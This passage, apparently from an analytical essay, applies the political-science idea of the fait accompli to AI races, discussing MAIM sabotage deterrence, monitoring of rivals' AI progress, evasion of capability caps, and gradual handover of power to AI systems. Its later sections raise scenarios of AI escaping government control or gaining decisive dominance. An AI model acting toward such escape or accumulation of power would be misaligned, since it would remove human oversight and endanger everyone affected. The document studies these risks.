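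Their best-documented case is Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim told him up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. By that September the North Koreans estimated that 500 to 2,400 Americans remained, and in April 1950 Stalin approved the attack. He told Kim that the war "should be quick and speedy", so that the Americans would have no time to organise strong resistance.

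Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal alone caused the invasion. Stalin had other motives, including keeping China from competing for leadership of the communist world. Still, the records show that he worried about what American troops could do in a battle.

But North Korea was trying to conquer a whole state, which in Altman's terms is brute force. The same applies to their argument that a large British force in Belgium would have deterred Germany in 1914. For limited seizures, Kofman argues nearly the opposite, that correcting the local military balance does little to deter a true fait accompli. A defender cannot station enough troops everywhere, so a challenger that wants only a small gain can look for a place where the balance still favours it.

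Other research is more favorable to tripwires. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 dissertation at the University of Chicago, argues that even a small force makes it hard for its government to back down, because nationalism makes the public care what happens to the troops. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, used data since the Second World War to compare the effects of where the United States keeps its forces. Deterrence worked better for allies when more American capability was on their territory, and failed more often when more of it was only nearby. This supports stationing forces on an ally's territory, but it does not show how small the force can be.

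The shift since 1980 towards seizing ungarrisoned land suggests that even a few soldiers discourage some challengers, but it could equally mean that the land still in dispute tends to be empty. A small garrison did not deter Argentina from seizing the Falklands, however, and Britain went to war although the landing had killed none of its marines.

### The Aosta Valley

A defender can sometimes reverse a seizure without escalating. Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French troops under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley, a province in northern Italy, against Allied plans. They meant to annex it as a "minor frontier adjustment" and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Arguing with the French failed, and expelling an ally by force would have been extremely disruptive. President Truman then told de Gaulle that the French army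 would receive no more American supplies until it left the valley, and the French withdrew.

This worked because the French army depended completely on American supplies. Truman only had to stop sending them, so the French had no attack to resist. To change the situation, they would have had to start a fight with their own supplier. The pressure also grew by itself. Cutting off supplies does little on the first day, and the side doing it never has to decide at a single moment whether to cause a disaster. The demand was also easy to understand, since the French could end the matter by leaving one valley.

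Few defenders have that kind of leverage over a challenger. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea, but the Russian army did not depend on Western supplies, and Russia kept the peninsula. Truman also acted before the French had annexed anything, while they were still calling their occupation an adjustment.

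## Does the idea fit technology and AI races?

Altman notes that a state can take some gains for itself, while other gains are worth nothing unless another government grants them. A government can move to the next stage of a nuclear programme without anyone's permission, but it cannot seize diplomatic recognition, as Northern Cyprus shows.

Under his definition, a gain in any technology is a fait accompli if one side takes it without the other's consent, it is limited enough for the loser to tolerate, and the loser would have to escalate to reverse it.

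The next stage of a nuclear programme usually counts as a fait accompli, because rival governments have not agreed to it, it may still fall short of a weapon, and stopping it may take sabotage or an air strike. A technical standard does not count, since it is useless until other countries adopt it. The theft of an AI model fits only partly. The thief acts without consent, and the loss is limited because the owner keeps the original. But nobody can take back a copied file, so escalation could only punish the theft.

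Writers on AI races mostly take their vocabulary from nuclear deterrence. Calling their scenarios faits accomplis means applying a label that political scientists developed to describe seizures of land.

### The race for superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would respond if a rival were building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

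*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attack. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government knows that its own bid would probably fail, none has much reason to make one.

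Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the dangerous stage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. A country that reached this stage first could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, then develop weapons that cancelled out its rivals' nuclear deterrents. An American promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This is the same commitment problem that can lead a state to seize land it might have negotiated for.

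Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could interfere, since the largest AI projects depend on conspicuous data centres and a fragile supply of advanced chips. Powerful states could delay that supply for months or years. Truman got the French out of the Aosta Valley in much the same way. Both approaches work only against a challenger that cannot supply itself.

MAIM differs from the response to a land seizure in its timing. A government that loses an island decides whether to fight after foreign troops have taken it. Under MAIM, the defender has to attack data centers before it has lost anything, which makes the burden of escalation even heavier.

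Hendrycks and Khoja try to lift this burden by arguing that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They were answering three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The dispute resembles the one over Berlin, where much depended on who would have to cross a frontier. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes.

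### Seeing the decisive step in time

A defender that must act early also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the United States and China could not follow each other's progress well enough to know this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much and is harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to build than leading American ones. Work spread over many laboratories is also harder to watch, and a government can falsely report that it is behind.

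A watcher might therefore miss the decisive step. It might also mistake a national cloud computing project for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly. Each side knows the other could make this mistake, so each has a reason to strike early.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to act. They add that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections. The point about visibility is fair, but it shows only that MAIM didn't create the problem. Rivals would still have to time their sabotage correctly, and having months to act helps only if they notice when the recursion begins.

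Troops on the ground are hard to overlook, so rivals usually know when land has been seized. But a government that had built superintelligence could keep quiet about it, and its rivals might not know there was anything to reverse.

### Why rivals might attack, and why they might not

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also predict attacks, but they start from the case for racing. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and which some Americans want to repeat with AI. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A rival government would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, even at some risk of war.

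The rival might hope to keep the fighting limited, as India did at Kargil. But India was attacking posts on its own side of a disputed line, and attacking data centres in another nuclear power's homeland would be far more provocative.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and they find a flaw in each. The rival might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then there is nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might think it could win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. A rival that can steal the research by spying will keep up, while one that cannot has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

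Real governments might still do nothing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that leaders have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Sabotage might not work, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China, both nuclear-armed, going to war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and Rendall et al. think a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

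The remark about science fiction may already be going out of date. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but a leader can believe that about trade or weapons without expecting superintelligence. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to build it.

Their reasons correspond to the terms of the worked example used for land. Suppose a government values its independence at 100 and thinks there is a probability q that its rival's project will end it. As before, let resistance succeed with probability 0.6 and cost 12. Sabotage is then worth attempting if

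0.6 × 100q > 12,

which means that q must be above 20%. If the danger of nuclear retaliation raises the cost to 48, q must be above 80%. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction will not reach either figure.

### A loss too large to accept

The main difference in an AI race is the size of the loss. A fait accompli works because the loser can live without what it has lost. Hendrycks and Khoja describe most military disadvantages as "costly but bearable", but argue that a rival with sole possession of superintelligence would probably be able to dominate everyone else. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the winner's head start as "fatal for the loser". It concludes that each side has an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to be first.

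A lead this large is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, one sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". In Altman's terms, taking such an advantage is closer to brute force than to a fait accompli, for the same reason that Kofman excludes invasions of Taiwan.

The result could still look like an accepted seizure. Suppose the project has succeeded, the defender has lost something worth 100, and resistance now has only a 5% chance of working. Fighting would recover 5 on average but bring losses of 12, so the defender gives way. It does so because it has almost no chance of winning, whereas a government that lets an island go does so because the island is not worth a war.

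The project resembles a fait accompli more closely while it is unfinished. The challenger builds on its own territory and hopes that nobody will attack, so any violence would have to start with its rivals. But they have much less reason to accept the project than Spain had to give way over Florida.

It is uncertain how bad coming second would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a variable in a model of two states that each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0.7, a safe loss is worth 30% as much as a safe win, and if W is 1, it is worth nothing. In the model, racing also carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both sides.

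In the model, racing is the only stable outcome when the two states are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe. A smaller W makes a mutual pause possible under more conditions. The states cannot sabotage each other, so the model cannot be used to predict whether a losing state would fight, but W would also matter to that decision.

### Small steps

There are reasons to think W is well below 1. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps". Progress would be uneven across fields, and many discoveries would take years to become a usable advantage. There would then be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest, and no obvious time to attack. Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, proposes that both powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that each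 make its own harder to disable.

Salami tactics, a long series of small advances, could work in the same way, though Mazarr does not mention them. In Maass's formula, the present loss i would be close to zero at every step, so the reason to resist would come almost entirely from x, the losses still to come. Katzke and Futerman think rivals would see those losses coming. If one country were steadily pulling ahead, the likely winner would be clear early on, and the others could intervene long before the end.

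AI also differs from territory in what rivals lose, which weakens the comparison. Land that one side gains is lost to the other, but when a country trains a better model, its rivals lose only relative position, which they may recover by training better models of their own. Katzke and Futerman expect the benefits of gradual progress to spread across borders and keep the other countries roughly level.

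Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise doubt that a small lead would be decisive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15 before it could dominate them. Supporters of racing seem to assume that, at some level, a lead of just one level would be enough.

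A gap that wide would be hard to open, because rivals could imitate the leader's models, steal them or sabotage the leader's work. An intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, might open it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such fast progress would also make it more likely that no government controlled the result. They also doubt that sabotage could halt progress for good, since better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

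*'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks what good it would do a leader to reach AGI a year or two before its rivals "and then stand by while they catch up". If the leader stands by, its gain is temporary and its rivals can probably tolerate it. To make the gain permanent, the leader would have to stop them from catching up. That would be much more visible than training a model, and rivals could still try to deter it.

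### Drawing a line

Since salami tactics exploit vague limits, one defence is to set precise ones. Governments or AI companies could agree on a limit to how capable models may become, so that rivals would know when a series of small steps had gone too far.

They would need a way to measure capability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A rule that no model may go below 5 on an agreed set of texts leaves much less to argue about than the rule against going in the water, where Schelling's child could argue about whether bare feet counted as being "in".

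But a limit on perplexity would be easy to get around. Companies also improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This can make a model better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could stay just within the limit while its models became much more capable. Territorial challengers adapted in a similar way when they switched to seizing land that had no garrison.

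A combination of measures might be harder to evade than a single number. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw their clearest line at an activity, the intelligence recursion. They think other limits can start out vague, as long as governments keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments. If talks failed, an early, mild act of sabotage could show that a rival had gone too far.

But a country can also approach recursive self-improvement in AI gradually. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI coding agents may already have begun the process. A ban on "fully autonomous" AI research would let companies reduce the human part of the work a little at a time, and they could dispute whether the research was "fully" autonomous for as long as anyone remained involved.

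### Products that are hard to remove

A technology can also become hard to reverse because people like using it. According to AI Frontiers, leading Chinese companies increasingly offer open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run. If many American companies built their products on these models because they were cheap and worked well, and Washington later decided this was a security risk, the dependence could be hard to undo.

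The spread of the models would not be a fait accompli. The American companies would have chosen them, so China would not have taken the gain without consent. The United States could require the companies to replace them under its own laws, without having to force China to give anything back. China might object, but the main difficulty would be that switching is slow and expensive.

If the Chinese government had promoted the models to make American companies dependent on them, their spread would be part of a deliberate strategy, though one that still relied on willing customers. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see open-source models as having long-term advantages in capturing "global AI network power". But seeing this benefit doesn't mean they planned for it, and cheap, useful software becomes embedded in a business whether or not anyone intended it to.

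Relations between AI companies and their own governments fit the definition better. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion article by Émile P. Torres, accuses the companies of "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people". Suppose a company rushes out a product before a law is ready, expecting that politicians will not dare to take it away from millions of users. The politicians could easily have refused permission beforehand, but now they can stop the product only by starting a conflict. That is the reasoning behind a fait accompli, although a government has legal authority over a company and does not risk a war by using it. Showing that a company had acted on this reasoning would require evidence about why it chose its release date, not just a count of its users.

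Often no one has planned a fait accompli. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ordinary adoption that becomes hard to undo, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that competition could lead people to hand over power to AI systems gradually, through a series of voluntary choices. Threats and tripwires do little to stop this process because no challenger is deciding whether to make the next move. Governments and companies would do better to keep alternatives available before they become dependent on AI systems.
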